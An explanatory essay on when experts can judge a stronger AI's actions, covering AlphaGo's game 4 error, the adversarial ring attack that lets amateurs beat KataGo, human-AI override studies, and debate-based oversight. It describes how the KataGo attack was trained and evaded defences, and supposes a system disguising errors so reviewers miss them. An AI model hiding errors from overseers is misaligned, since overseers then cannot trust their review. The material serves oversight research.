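AlphaGo's mistake was to answer at K10 on move 79. *Human outsmarts AI* (us-patent.info, 2016) reproduces the posts in which Hassabis explained the error. The value network's output was around 70% at move 79 and fell sharply only at about move 87. Hassabis first wrote that AlphaGo came to a "realisation" at move 87, then clarified that he meant only this output.

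AlphaGo's worst moves came after its estimated chance of winning fell. It played very poorly from move 87 to move 101, and Lee was ahead by move 92. David Ormerod of the news site Go Game Guru thought these moves were typical of programs that use AlphaGo's kind of tree search. Such a program plays the move with the highest estimated chance of winning. Once every sensible line leads to a loss, this can be a move that works only if the opponent misses an obvious reply, or one that delays the loss beyond the depth of the search. AlphaGo resigned after 180 moves.

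Commentators had become more cautious since the second game. According to TechYes' *Go champion Lee Se-dol strikes back to beat Google's DeepMind AI* (2016), they wondered whether AlphaGo's baffling moves were mistakes or unusual strategies that would eventually work. American Go E-Journal's *Lee Sedol Notches Win Against AlphaGo in DeepMind Challenge Game 4* (2016) reports that Song Taegon, a nine-dan professional who commentated in Korean, said after the fourth game that players had begun to rethink moves they used to consider bad. This caution was reasonable after the first three games, but it made real errors harder to recognize.

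### Does move 78 work?

Experts praised the wedge at once. Redmond called it "really brilliant," and Gu Li called it divine. But Garlock reports that by the next day, Redmond had reviewed the game carefully and was convinced that the move didn't work.

Others had doubted the wedge during the game. A contributor to apetresc's forum thread *Sedol's wedge in game 4 against AlphaGo* (2016) noted that the commentators on the American Go Association's broadcast could not make it work if Black answered correctly. In *Revisiting Lee Sedol's match 4 "God move" with Leela Zero* (2018), the same contributor, a strong British amateur, gave the correct answer as L10, the point directly below Lee's stone, where Black would have threatened to capture the stone on the next move. AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (9p)* (2020) supports these doubts, reporting that KataGo would have kept a comfortable lead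 after move 78.

This doesn't make move 78 a mistake. If Lee was already losing, every move would have lost against best play, so the wedge didn't make his position worse. Solomon, a strong American amateur writing in apetresc's thread, thought it was the best move on the board because it was the most complicated and so the most likely to make AlphaGo go wrong. A player who is behind should care more about a move's practical chances than about whether it is sound. People who praised the move early on confused the two. Because Lee had won, they assumed the move had won the game on its merits, and later writers overrated move 37 in much the same way.

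### What went wrong inside AlphaGo

David Silver cancelled the team's plans for the next day so they could look for bugs, according to IT Brew's *Where does AlphaGo go now* (2025). After the game, Silver compared the problem to a hole in AlphaGo's knowledge, beSUCCESS reports. A program that learns from self-play can have such holes without its developers knowing where they are, and Silver said internal tests alone were unlikely to find them.

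In a talk at Leiden University in June 2016, Aja Huang offered two possible explanations for AlphaGo's wrong answer to move 78, according to a summary in *AlphaGo "Bug" Is Fixed*, a forum thread started by wineandgolover. One was a horizon effect, meaning that the right answer lay deeper in the tree than AlphaGo's search had reached. The other was a weakness in the value network, which had seen too few similar positions in training. Huang put question marks after both. He said the latest version answered move 78 correctly, and the person who summarized the talk understood that the fix was mostly more training. This doesn't settle the cause, because a better-trained network both improves the estimates and directs the search towards better moves.

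AlphaGo gave move 78 a probability of about one in ten thousand, and people sometimes blame this for the loss. A researcher on the team mentioned the figure in an interview with the University of Toronto, but also said it was difficult to tell which weakness had led to the loss. The low probability can explain why AlphaGo didn't prepare for the wedge, but not, by itself, why it replied badly, because AlphaGo searched again once the stone was on the board.

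Leela Zero, which was trained differently from AlphaGo, made the same mistake in the same position. It was an open program built on the published method of AlphaGo Zero, and it learned without human games. The player who started the 2018 thread had it continue the game from move 78 and found that its first replies matched AlphaGo's.

According to DW, Lee thought AlphaGo had more trouble playing black and responded badly to unexpected moves. The first claim is doubtful, since AlphaGo had won game 2 as black. The second describes game 4 well, but Lee had only one win to base it on.

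### Moves that only looked slack

Some of AlphaGo's apparent errors arose because it tried to maximize its chance of winning, not its margin. Suppose one move gives it an 80% chance of winning, typically by 20 points, and another gives it a 99% chance, typically by a point and a half. AlphaGo plays the second, which to a commentator counting territory seems to lose more than 18 points.

Go players call a move slack if it gains less than it could. One example is AlphaGo's move 167 in the second game against Lee. Commentators thought it was a blatant mistake that gave Lee a fighting chance, but AlphaGo won 44 moves later. An Younggil, an eight-dan professional, suggested that a slack-looking move by AlphaGo might be better read as a declaration of victory.

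To tell a slack move from a blunder, an analyst needs to know how many points the move lost and how much it reduced the chance of winning. A move that loses many points but barely reduces the chance of winning is a mistake only for a player who cares about the margin. The commentators in Seoul could estimate the points lost but had no reliable way to estimate the change in winning chances, so they judged AlphaGo by its margin, which it wasn't trying to maximize.

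But this defence can excuse too much. AlphaGo's estimate of its chances could be wrong, as it was at move 79, and a large lead leaves room for later misjudgements.

In *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo's Wins*, Yudkowsky (2016) at first suspected that the professionals had misread the first two games as even while Lee's chances were steadily shrinking. After the fourth game, he wrote that the games might instead have looked close because of a quirk in AlphaGo's search method. He now thought the program was probably "superhuman with bugs", meaning that most of its seemingly "stupid" moves were too smart for people to understand, but a few were actually stupid.

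### How amateurs came to beat KataGo

The fourth game was a single loss by an early program, and more training fixed that error. In 2022, researchers ran a stronger test by searching for positions that KataGo misjudged.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program, the adversary, solely to beat KataGo. The adversary played against fixed copies of KataGo rather than copies of itself, starting with early, weak versions and moving on to stronger ones as it learned to beat them. It learned only from its own side of the games. During its search, it could query KataGo's network for the likely moves in any position and use them to predict replies, but it had no access to the network's internal workings.

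The first successful adversary beat KataGo by inducing it to pass too early. A Go game ends when both players pass, and the computer scoring rules put the adversary ahead at that point. It won 99.9% of its games, but only against KataGo playing without search. According to *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failures Modes* (2023), a post from CHAI, a research centre at the University of California, Berkeley, some Go players doubted that this was a real weakness because it depended on scoring rules that people don't use. The researchers then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early, and trained a new adversary.

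The second attack needs no unusual scoring. The adversary lures KataGo into building a large ring of connected stones, then slowly surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo treats the ring as almost impossible to capture and plays elsewhere. For most of the game it estimates its chance of winning at over 99%, and the estimate often collapses only one move before the adversary captures the ring.

This adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo searching 4,096 visits per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. More search helped, but KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games at ten million visits per move, which takes over an hour per move even on high-end consumer hardware. Training the adversary took about 14% as much computing power as training KataGo.

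The adversary beats KataGo, which beats professionals, but even amateurs easily beat the adversary. A single strength rating can't describe these results, so KataGo's general superiority doesn't guarantee that its judgement is better than a professional's in every position.

Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers, learned the method by studying the adversary's games. Without computer help, he won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public Go server. He even won after giving it a nine-stone head start, an advantage that would let a human professional beat any opponent almost every time. The paper describes Pelrine as a Go expert and CHAI describes him as an amateur, which are compatible because strong amateurs know a great deal about Go. Other players have since used the method against several other leading programs.

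In these games, the weaker player correctly judged a position that the stronger program got wrong. A person watching KataGo ignore the ring would have correctly called its moves mistakes, because they served no deeper plan.

### Defences that didn't hold

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its training games from positions where the ring attack was already under way. The original adversary soon stopped working. In one test against a network from May 2023, it lost all 50 games. Wang and colleagues then gave the adversary more training, and it won 47% of 400 games against the same network at 4,096 visits, using a slightly different ring.

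Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences more thoroughly in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*. The first was KataGo's own defence, after another year of training and with more attack positions. For the second, the researchers trained KataGo and an adversary against each other in nine alternating rounds. For the third, they trained a new program with a different type of neural network. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbouring patches of the board. Wu had suggested that such a network might learn to judge whether stones are safe by a local method that fails on large groups. The researchers therefore used a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly.

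| Defence | KataGo's or the new program's search, in visits per move | Games won by a ring attack |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo's training on attack positions, December 2023 network | 4,096 | 65% |
| The same, May 2024 network | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences did make attacks harder. After the nine rounds, a newly trained adversary won 81% of games when KataGo searched 512 visits per move, but only 4% at 4,096. Defending against an attack that KataGo had already faced also took little compute. But the defences failed against adversaries that could adapt, and the new attacks often differed from earlier ones in ways a person would hardly notice. One adversary found a different weakness, inducing KataGo to give away two stones for no benefit. A rule against repeating earlier board positions then stopped KataGo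 from taking a stone back. This attack won 91% of games at 512 visits.

The transformer also lost, so the convolutional design was not the only cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, in which a program plays only opponents that share its blind spots, but they do not rule out a problem with deep learning more generally. Huang's second explanation for game 4, that training had included too few relevant positions, was similar.

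Wu thinks programs are weakest in sharp tactical fights. This fits game 4, where the wedge created such a fight, better than it fits the ring attack. Move 37 called for slower judgement about small advantages, and Wu considers it unheard of for a person to outplay the best programs at that. The ring attack also ends in a capture, but KataGo goes wrong much earlier by wrongly evaluating the ring as safe, and searching millions of visits often fails to correct the error.

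### The Deep Blue bug

Experts can also make the opposite error and find deep insight in a move that had none. The usual example comes from May 1997, when IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match. Near the end of the first game, which Kasparov won, Deep Blue made a puzzling rook move and resigned soon afterwards. The story goes that a bug had made the program choose the move more or less at random. Kasparov's team is said to have concluded that Deep Blue had looked many moves ahead and rejected a more natural move because it would lose. In the most dramatic version, this impression unsettled Kasparov so much that he lost the match.

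Some parts of this story are better supported than others. Its best-known source is the statistician Nate Silver's book *The Signal and the Noise* (2012), which relies on Murray Campbell, one of Deep Blue's builders, for its account of the bug. Campbell was in a position to know, but he spoke about fifteen years later. The team's interpretation comes from Kasparov's side and is also plausible. The effect on the rest of the match is speculation, because Kasparov had many other reasons to play badly in the later games, including pressure and suspicion of IBM.

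The example also doesn't quite fit its place in the table. Deep Blue was already losing when it made the move, so a better one would probably not have saved the game. Kasparov's team reportedly misjudged the reason for the move. They assumed there must be a good reason for a strong program's move, and analyzed it until they found one.

### Libratus's oversized bets

Besides Move 37, experts have come to accept other strange choices by programs. In 2017 Libratus, a program built by a team that included Noam Brown, beat leading professionals at two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, a form of poker in which players may bet any amount up to everything they have. According to Brown, whose account Dharna and colleagues reprint, a person would usually bet between $25 and $100 into a $100 pot, or perhaps $150 when feeling adventurous, while Libratus sometimes bet around $10,000.

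Poker players call a bet larger than the pot an overbet. Brown said strong players had mostly avoided very large overbets because they associated them with bad players who bet everything for no reason.

Such a bet can work because a player who overbets can bluff nearly as often as they bet with a winning hand, and the opponent still gains nothing by calling. Suppose a player bets B into a pot of P, and the opponent holds a hand that beats only a bluff. Calling risks B to win P + B, so it breaks even if the bettor is bluffing with probability B / (P + 2B). With a pot of 100, this is one third for a bet of 100 and almost one half for a bet of 10,000. The bad players had made the same bets with the wrong mixture of bluffs and winning hands. Someone who bluffs too often loses large sums when opponents call, and someone who overbets only with excellent hands wins small pots when everyone folds.

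The evidence for the overbets is stronger in one way than the evidence from AlphaGo's victory. Libratus used them repeatedly, and its opponents still lost, even though at the end of each day they received a record of every hand it had held, including hands it would normally have kept hidden. But the result tested Libratus's whole strategy, not just the overbets. Brown also says that overbets became much more popular in high-stakes poker afterwards, though he is not a neutral witness.

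Fan Hui wrongly thought that one move in a particular position was bad. The poker professionals instead had a rule against a whole class of bets, formed by watching people use those bets badly. The rule was sensible advice for most players, but it failed when a program could calculate the right mixture.

### Why the vindicated moves are famous

*Go world champion Lee Sedol scores first victory against Google's DeepMind AlphaGo* (IBTimes UK, 2016) reproduces a post from the day of the fourth game in which Hassabis predicted that people would discuss moves 37 and 78 for a very long time. He was right, but game 4 became famous for Lee's wedge at move 78 and not for AlphaGo's reply at move 79, the error that lost the game. AlphaGo also made what Hassabis called a bad mistake early in the fifth game, but fewer people remember it because AlphaGo recovered and won.

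The strange moves people have heard of are a biased sample of the strange moves programs have made. People retell the ones that proved experts wrong because the outcome is surprising, but they have no reason to retell the ones that experts correctly called bad.

When writers prefer to retell the cases where a program was right, the resulting bias can be large. Suppose experts object to 100 moves by a program, of which 20 are sound and 80 are mistakes. If writers retell half of the sound moves and one in forty of the mistakes, readers will hear about ten sound moves and two mistakes. They will conclude that the program was right in 83% of these disagreements, when it was right in 20%. These numbers are invented, but any such preference makes the program seem right more often than it was.

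People who collect examples of surprising AI behaviour select them in a similar way. Dharna and colleagues chose their 26 anecdotes because they were striking. The collection includes plenty of harmful or useless behaviour as well as successes, but it leaves out programs that fail in boring ways, so nobody can use it to estimate how often strange behaviour is sound.

The attacks on KataGo are biased in the other direction, because researchers searched for positions that would defeat the program. CHAI notes that such positions rarely occur in human games. We can learn almost nothing from a 97% loss rate against an adversary about how often KataGo blunders in ordinary play. To estimate how often it does, or how often experts are right to object, someone would have to choose the moves before knowing how they turned out. They could, for example, record every move that commentators criticized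 during a set of live games and check each one with a stronger program.

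## How much should an expert's objection count against a stronger system?

How much an expert's objection should count depends on how often the system makes mistakes and how well the expert can tell mistakes from sound actions. In March 2016, when AlphaGo was two games ahead, Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that the professionals could no longer tell its mistakes from its good moves, and that their disagreement with the program was evidence of their own errors. He partly withdrew the argument within days, but it still applies to some systems and some experts. Researchers have since measured what happens when doctors and courts can overrule a machine that is usually right.

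### The efficiency argument

Suppose a professional thinks X is the best move and AlphaGo plays Y. Yudkowsky concluded that the professional had overrated X or underrated Y, though the natural conclusion is that AlphaGo made a mistake.

This follows if the program has a property he called instrumental efficiency. A system is efficient relative to a person if the person can't predict any systematic way in which its actions fall short of its goal. Such a system may still make mistakes. Yudkowsky thought only that human professionals couldn't see where AlphaGo fell short, not that it played perfectly. He compared it with the S&P 500, an index of the share prices of large American companies. After a large move, the index's earlier level can look wrong in hindsight, but an ordinary investor can't say beforehand whether it will rise or fall. Someone who sees a profitable pattern in its chart is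 probably mistaken, however sensible the reasoning sounds.

Yudkowsky observed that early chess programs had habits people could describe, such as moving the queen too much or misunderstanding the centre, but that such descriptions stopped being useful as the programs improved. He argued that a master predicting a modern program's move without a computer can do no better than ask which move leads to a win. If the master knew of a habit that departed from winning play, the program would be inefficient relative to the master, who could try to exploit the habit.

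Yudkowsky also explained why experts may fail to recognize a good solution. He imagined someone in the 11th century who can search through huge numbers of designs for cooling a house, but can judge them only with 11th-century knowledge. A design that evaporates water might look promising, because sweat cools the skin. But the searcher would dismiss a working design for an air conditioner as nonsense, because air conditioners rely on a relation between pressure and heat that nobody understood yet.

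The searcher's difficulty comes from having only the diagram. Anyone who switched on a working air conditioner would feel the cold air, even without knowing any thermodynamics. Experts who must approve an action before it happens are in the searcher's position, while experts who can try it first are much better off. Yudkowsky accepted that Go, with its fixed and fully known rules, offers less room for such solutions than the physical world does. The professionals in Seoul who looked at move 37 knew all the rules that governed it but lacked a reliable sense of what the resulting position was worth.

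### What the fourth game changed

After AlphaGo collapsed in the fourth game, Yudkowsky added a note to the top of the essay saying that the loss had at least partially invalidated it. He called the range of ability in which a machine is partly superhuman but still has flaws that a person can understand and sometimes exploit the "Kasparov Window". He wrote that this range might be wider than he had thought. He kept his argument unchanged for chess, where he believed programs had passed this range years earlier.

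Yudkowsky expected stronger Go programs to settle the matter within a few years, but their evidence is mixed. Although KataGo's analysis supports AlphaGo's choice of move 37, KataGo loses to amateurs who use the ring attack. Anyone who has studied that attack can predict that KataGo will overrate the safety of the ring, the kind of systematic error an efficient system wouldn't make. KataGo may be close to efficient relative to professionals in slow positions with many small trade-offs, but it is inefficient relative to a well-informed amateur in ring positions. A claim of efficiency therefore has to specify the kind of position as well as the system and the judge.

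Nobody could have worked out from AlphaGo's three straight wins which positions it misjudged. A commentator who followed the essay's rule during the fourth game would have trusted AlphaGo's reply to Lee's wedge, and that reply lost AlphaGo the game.

### An objection in numbers

How much an expert's objection should count depends heavily on the system's error rate. In an example with assumed numbers, experts review 1,000 of a system's actions and object to 90% of the real errors and 5% of the sound actions.

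| | If 2% of actions are errors | If 30% of actions are errors |
|---|---|---|
| Errors | 20 | 300 |
| Objections to errors | 18 | 270 |
| Objections to sound actions | 49 | 35 |
| Chance that an objection is right | 27% | 89% |

The experts are equally skilled in both columns. Most of their objections to the better system are wrong simply because it takes so many sound actions that they could mistakenly object to.

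If e is the share of the system's actions that are errors, h the share of errors that experts object to, and f the share of sound actions they object to, then by Bayes' rule the chance that an action is an error, given an objection, is he / (he + f(1 − e)). An objection multiplies the odds of an error by h/f. Here h is 90% and f is 5%, so that factor is 18. An objection is therefore more likely right than wrong once the system's error rate exceeds about 5%.

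Even in the first column, an action the expert objects to has a 27% chance of being an error, compared with 2% for all actions. An overseer with time to examine only the 67 disputed actions would find 18 of the 20 errors, so objections are worth examining even though most of them are mistaken.

The 5% rate of false objections is an average, and experts probably object far more often to sound actions that break a familiar rule. Suppose they object to 40% of these. The multiplier then falls from 18 to 2.25, and an objection raises the chance of error from 2% to only about 4%. That chance would be higher if unfamiliar actions include more errors than familiar ones, which they may. Fan Hui's first reaction to move 37, that no human would play it, was this weaker kind of objection. An objection that names a consequence, such as the opponent now being able to capture a particular group, deserves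 more weight because people can check it.

Efficiency is the case where h equals f. The experts are as likely to object to a sound action as to an error, so the multiplier is one and an objection is no evidence of an error. This can be true even of a system that often errs, if the experts can't tell its errors from its sound actions. Yudkowsky's argument is therefore mainly about the experts' ability to tell the two apart. A strong system's low error rate is a separate reason to give objections less weight, but not zero weight.

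### When an error costs more than a success gains

An overseer also has to consider how much harm the action would do if the objection is right. Let G be the gain from allowing a sound action instead of using the fallback, L the loss from allowing an error, and p the chance that the action is an error, given the objection. Allowing the action is worth (1 − p)G − pL on average, compared with zero for the fallback. The overseer should overrule the system when L/G is greater than (1 − p)/p.

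With p at 27%, that threshold is about 2.7. If the possible gain and loss are both one unit, allowing the action is worth 0.73 − 0.27, or about half a unit, so the overseer should allow it. If the loss is ten times the gain, allowing the action is worth 0.73 − 2.7, a loss of about two units, so the overseer should overrule it even though the expert is probably mistaken about it. With p at 89%, the overseer should overrule the action unless the gain is about eight times the loss or more.

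For move 37, G was close to zero, so forbidding it would have been a misjudgement that cost almost nothing.

If the overseer can delay the action and check it, checking may be better than either allowing or overruling it. In the case where the loss is ten times the gain, a check that always reveals the truth lets the overseer avoid the loss and keep an expected gain of up to 0.73 units, compared with zero for overruling outright. There may be no time to check during a timed game or a battle.

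### Judging the action and judging its source

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes output-focused evaluation, which examines the work itself, from process-focused evaluation, which examines whatever produced it. A reader checking a string theory textbook for accuracy can try to follow the physics, or can ask about the reputation of the professors who wrote it and the peer review. An expert who calls a move bad is evaluating the output. Yudkowsky's reply, that AlphaGo doesn't make mistakes a professional can see, is about the process.

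The calculation above combines evidence about the process (the system's error rate) with evidence about the output (the expert's objection). Carlsmith points out that the strength of evidence about the output can depend on what we know about the process. A detective may believe Bob's alibi because it is detailed and consistent, and because Bob probably couldn't invent such a story. If Bob were a superintelligence, the same details would be much weaker evidence. Likewise, a manager's review of an employee's code might catch accidental bugs but miss ones the employee deliberately hid.

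Suppose again that 30% of actions are errors. If experts catch 90% of the errors, an action that draws no objection has only a 4% chance of being one. If the system disguises its errors and experts catch just 10%, the chance is 29%, so the experts' silence is almost no evidence that the action is sound. An overseer who wants to rely on experts' approval therefore needs some evidence that the system isn't trying to deceive them.

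Deferring to a system over an expert's objection requires strong process evidence, starting with a track record on the same sort of task. When people can't grade a task directly, Carlsmith suggests studying how the system generalizes from easier ones. For example, researchers who can grade physics problems at difficulty levels one and two, but not three, could train a system on level one and test it on level two. Success would be some evidence about how it would do on level three. Such extrapolation is risky, since KataGo's success in ordinary games didn't show how it would handle ring-shaped groups of stones.

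The overseer also needs to know what the system is trying to achieve. Yudkowsky discusses an imaginary AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. If it does Y when an observer expected X, the observer should infer that Y leads to more paperclips, but that is no reason to allow Y. A system's efficiency is a reason to trust its actions only if the overseer shares its goal. DeepMind could state AlphaGo's goal exactly, but another system's reward may be misspecified. An expert can then be right that an action isn't what people want, even if the system has correctly judged that it earns more reward.

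Finally, nobody should be steering the system towards its weak spots. An error rate of 2% is an average over the situations that normally arise. An opponent who can choose the situations, as the attackers of KataGo did, can make that average irrelevant. This matters most in the military cases from Simpson and from Hill and Blair, where the enemy has a strong incentive to look for situations the system handles badly.

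### What people do with a veto

Experiments can show whether people who are allowed to overrule a machine use that power well. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each measured the performance of people alone, an AI system alone, and the two together. In more than 95% of the combined systems, the person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input.

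They measured differences with Hedges' g, which divides the gap between two average scores by the typical spread of scores. People with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64. But they did worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23. The result depended heavily on who was stronger:

- When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both, with a g of +0.46.
- When the AI was better, adding the person made its results worse, with a g of −0.54.

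One team in the analysis used the same interface, the same pool of participants and an equally accurate AI for different tasks. The AI was right 73% of the time in both tasks below.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in pictures | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust themselves, so their objections distinguish the AI's errors from its sound advice more reliably. The hotel participants could hardly judge the reviews, and by overriding the AI they scored four points lower than if they had accepted all its answers. This explanation is a hypothesis, and most of the AI systems in these experiments were far weaker than current ones. The pattern is still a bad sign for experts who oversee a stronger system,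 because they are by definition worse at the task than the system.

Accuracy scores also usually count every error equally, however much harm it does, but the main reason to give someone a veto may be to prevent one very harmful error. A veto could therefore be worth having even if it lowers average accuracy.

### Why good advice goes to waste

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) shows in more detail how the combination fails. The researchers asked 227 radiologists to assess chest X-rays with and without an AI's predictions, and with and without the patient's clinical history. They scored each answer against the pooled opinion of five specialists. By this standard, the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists.

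Seeing the AI's predictions brought the radiologists' estimates about 18% closer to the AI's but didn't make them more accurate on average. The predictions made the estimates more accurate when the AI was confident that a condition was absent and less accurate when the AI was uncertain. They also made the estimates less accurate when radiologists working without the AI were highly confident that a condition was absent. Seeing the clinical history, which the AI didn't have, did improve the radiologists' accuracy.

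Agarwal and colleagues attribute the failure to two mistakes. The radiologists gave the AI too little weight relative to their own view, and they treated the two opinions as independent, although both came largely from the same image. If a faint shadow on an X-ray misleads both the radiologist and the AI, their agreement looks like independent confirmation but is closer to the same evidence counted twice. In the researchers' model, ignoring this overlap can make decisions worse than having no advice, while underweighting good advice can only waste it. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a theoretical paper, likewise finds conditions under which informative AI advice makes human decisions strictly worse.

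Given these mistakes, Agarwal and colleagues calculate that it would usually be best to send each case either to the AI or to a radiologist working without it. The radiologists' opinions still contained useful information, since an ideal reader who combined both sources correctly would do better than the AI alone. Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* similarly reports that, in a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses, pooling the separate diagnoses of people and AI systems gave better results than either group alone, because the two made different errors. Much of the value of an expert's opinion is lost when the expert has to combine it with the AI's.

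Other studies also find people sticking to their own view. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants kept giving weight to their first assessment even though the AI was often more accurate. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) tested 50 physicians with or without access to a language model. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the median score was 76% for physicians with the model and 74% for those without it, which was not a statistically significant difference. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the unassisted group.

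### Which overrides are worth having

Expert objections are more valuable when experts know something the system doesn't. In Go they have no such advantage, because players and spectators all see the whole board. In court, a judge may learn facts about a defendant that the algorithm wasn't given.

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied bail judges who could override an algorithm's recommendation to release or detain a defendant. The US National Bureau of Economic Research describes the method in its summary, *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024). In data from one American city between October 2016 and March 2020, judges overrode the algorithm for 12% of the defendants it recommended releasing and 54% of those it recommended detaining. For each judge, the researchers compared the misconduct rate among released defendants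 with the rate expected if the algorithm had chosen the same number of people to release.

Misconduct was 2.4 percentage points higher under the judges. About 90% of them did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10% did better, and were more likely to use relevant information that the algorithm lacked, such as drug problems or whether the defendant could afford bail. The weaker judges reacted strongly to unrelated events. After hearing the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, they became less likely to release other defendants, by up to about 12 percentage points.

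The city's average would have been a poor guide to any one judge. Forbidding all overrides would have improved the average but lost the contribution of the best 10% of judges. To keep that contribution, a court would need records of how each judge's past overrides had turned out.

*Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* (Yi, Chae and colleagues, 2026) measured how often clinicians were right when they rejected a good system's answer. Thirteen clinicians, from trainees to professors, diagnosed 100 images, then diagnosed them again three months later with an AI's answers in view. The AI chose the right main diagnosis for 95 of the images. The clinicians' first diagnosis differed from the AI's 499 times. On the second reading, they adopted the AI's answer in 395 of these cases and were right 95.9% of the time. They rejected it in the other 104 cases and were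 right in 33 (31.7%).

A clinician who rejected the AI's answer could be right only if the AI was wrong. The AI was therefore wrong in at least 32% of the cases where someone rejected its answer, compared with 5% of all images. This is close to the hypothetical example, in which an objection raised the chance of error from 2% to 27%. A rejection made an AI error more likely, but accepting the AI's answer in these cases would still have been right more often than rejecting it. Yi and colleagues used only images on which two specialists had agreed, which made the test easier than real practice in one respect. On harder images, a clinician's objection might be stronger or weaker evidence of an AI error.

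### When experts stop objecting

Experts who trust a machine can also miss errors they would have caught alone. This is called automation bias, and it lowers h, the share of errors that draw an objection. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Even very experienced radiologists, who gave the right rating 82.3% of the time when the suggestion was correct, did so only 45.5% of the time when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the rate fell from 79.7% to 19.8%.

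The fake system had a perfect record on the same kind of task, which should increase trust, but that record covered only ten cases. A system that errs 30% of the time, as this one later did, would get ten in a row right about once in 35 attempts. The radiologists also saw the system's suggestion before giving their own rating. An overseer could keep an expert's opinion independent of the machine's answer by recording the opinion first.

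Other studies found smaller effects in the same direction. *From model failure to system harm* cites a randomized study of 457 clinicians in which a systematically biased AI reduced accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, and image-based explanations didn't significantly protect against this. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* reports that doctors using the AI gave the same wrong diagnosis as it did in 56.9% of the cases where it erred. Unassisted doctors gave that diagnosis in 40.4% of those cases, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. Without the unassisted group, a reader might have blamed the AI for many errors that doctors would have made anyway.

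*Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) cites research by Sele and Chugunova, who found that people were less likely to intervene on the least accurate recommendations. With such monitors, the multiplier would be below one, so an intervention would be slight evidence that the recommendation was good.

In hospitals, it is harder to tell whether people have learned to trust a machine or stopped checking it. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, studied 389 radiologists at a large American health system that introduced an AI tool for detecting blood clots in the lungs. In the first year, radiologists rejected 30% of the clots the tool reported, and by the second year they rejected 12%. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues say either learning or automation bias could explain the drop.

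Follow-up scans give a little evidence about who was right. Some patients had another scan within 30 days after a radiologist rejected the AI's finding. In 65.4% of these cases, the radiologist and the AI agreed that the second scan showed no clot, and in 30.8% they agreed that it showed one. This seems to favour the radiologists, but fewer than 4% of all patients had a second scan, doctors didn't choose them at random, and clots can form or dissolve within a month.

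People are more likely to learn when to object if they find out how their decisions turned out. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind Vaccaro and colleagues' analysis. Only ten gave any participants the right answer after each case. When participants received both this feedback and explanations of the AI's advice, humans and AI together tended to do better than the better of the two alone (g = 0.30), although the uncertainty range included no effect. With explanations but no feedback, they did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.31). Explanations may help mainly when people can discover which ones go with wrong answers. None of the 74 papers varied feedback experimentally, so other differences between the studies could be responsible.

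## Can a weaker judge be helped to assess a stronger player's move?

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, April 2025), a paper from Google DeepMind's safety researchers, uses AlphaGo to illustrate a problem with overseeing advanced AI. Its example is a person trying to determine how good one of the program's moves is. The paper proposes amplified oversight, in which AI systems help an overseer judge outputs that are too hard to judge alone. This help works best when an action's merit depends on something the overseer can check. Move 37 is a harder case than most of the tasks researchers have used to test the idea, because its merit did not depend on something an overseer could check.

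Shah and colleagues set the target that an overseer's verdict should be as good as if the overseer understood every reason behind the system's output and could reflect without limit on the decision. Understanding the reasons would not be enough. AlphaGo answered Lee's wedge wrongly in the fourth game partly because it estimated its chance of winning at about 70%. An overseer who knew that would still have had to work out that the estimate was wrong. Nobody can reflect without limit, so practical methods can only approximate the target.

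### A debate about a Go move

One such method is debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018. In the version that Shah and colleagues describe, two copies of a model point out flaws in each other's outputs to a human judge, and training rewards the copy that convinces the judge. If one copy's output contains a subtle flaw that the judge would miss, the other copy should expose it.

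A debate about a Go move could run as follows:

1. The program proposes a move for Black. One copy, the defender, claims that the move leaves Black at least even.
2. The other copy, the critic, disputes this and names White's best reply.
3. The defender names Black's answer, the critic names White's next move, and they continue in turn.
4. They stop at a position the judge can assess unaided, for example because one side has plainly lost a group of stones.
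5. The judge decides who was right, and training rewards the winner.

The judge follows a single line of play, although the defender's claim covers every reply White could make. With about 200 options a turn, ten moves can unfold in roughly 10²³ ways, far too many to check, so the debaters choose which one to show the judge. The defender has a good answer to whatever the critic tries if the claim is true, but if it is false, the critic has at least one reply that the defender can't meet. Both earn reward by finding their strongest moves, so the judge may see the key line even if they could never have found it themselves.

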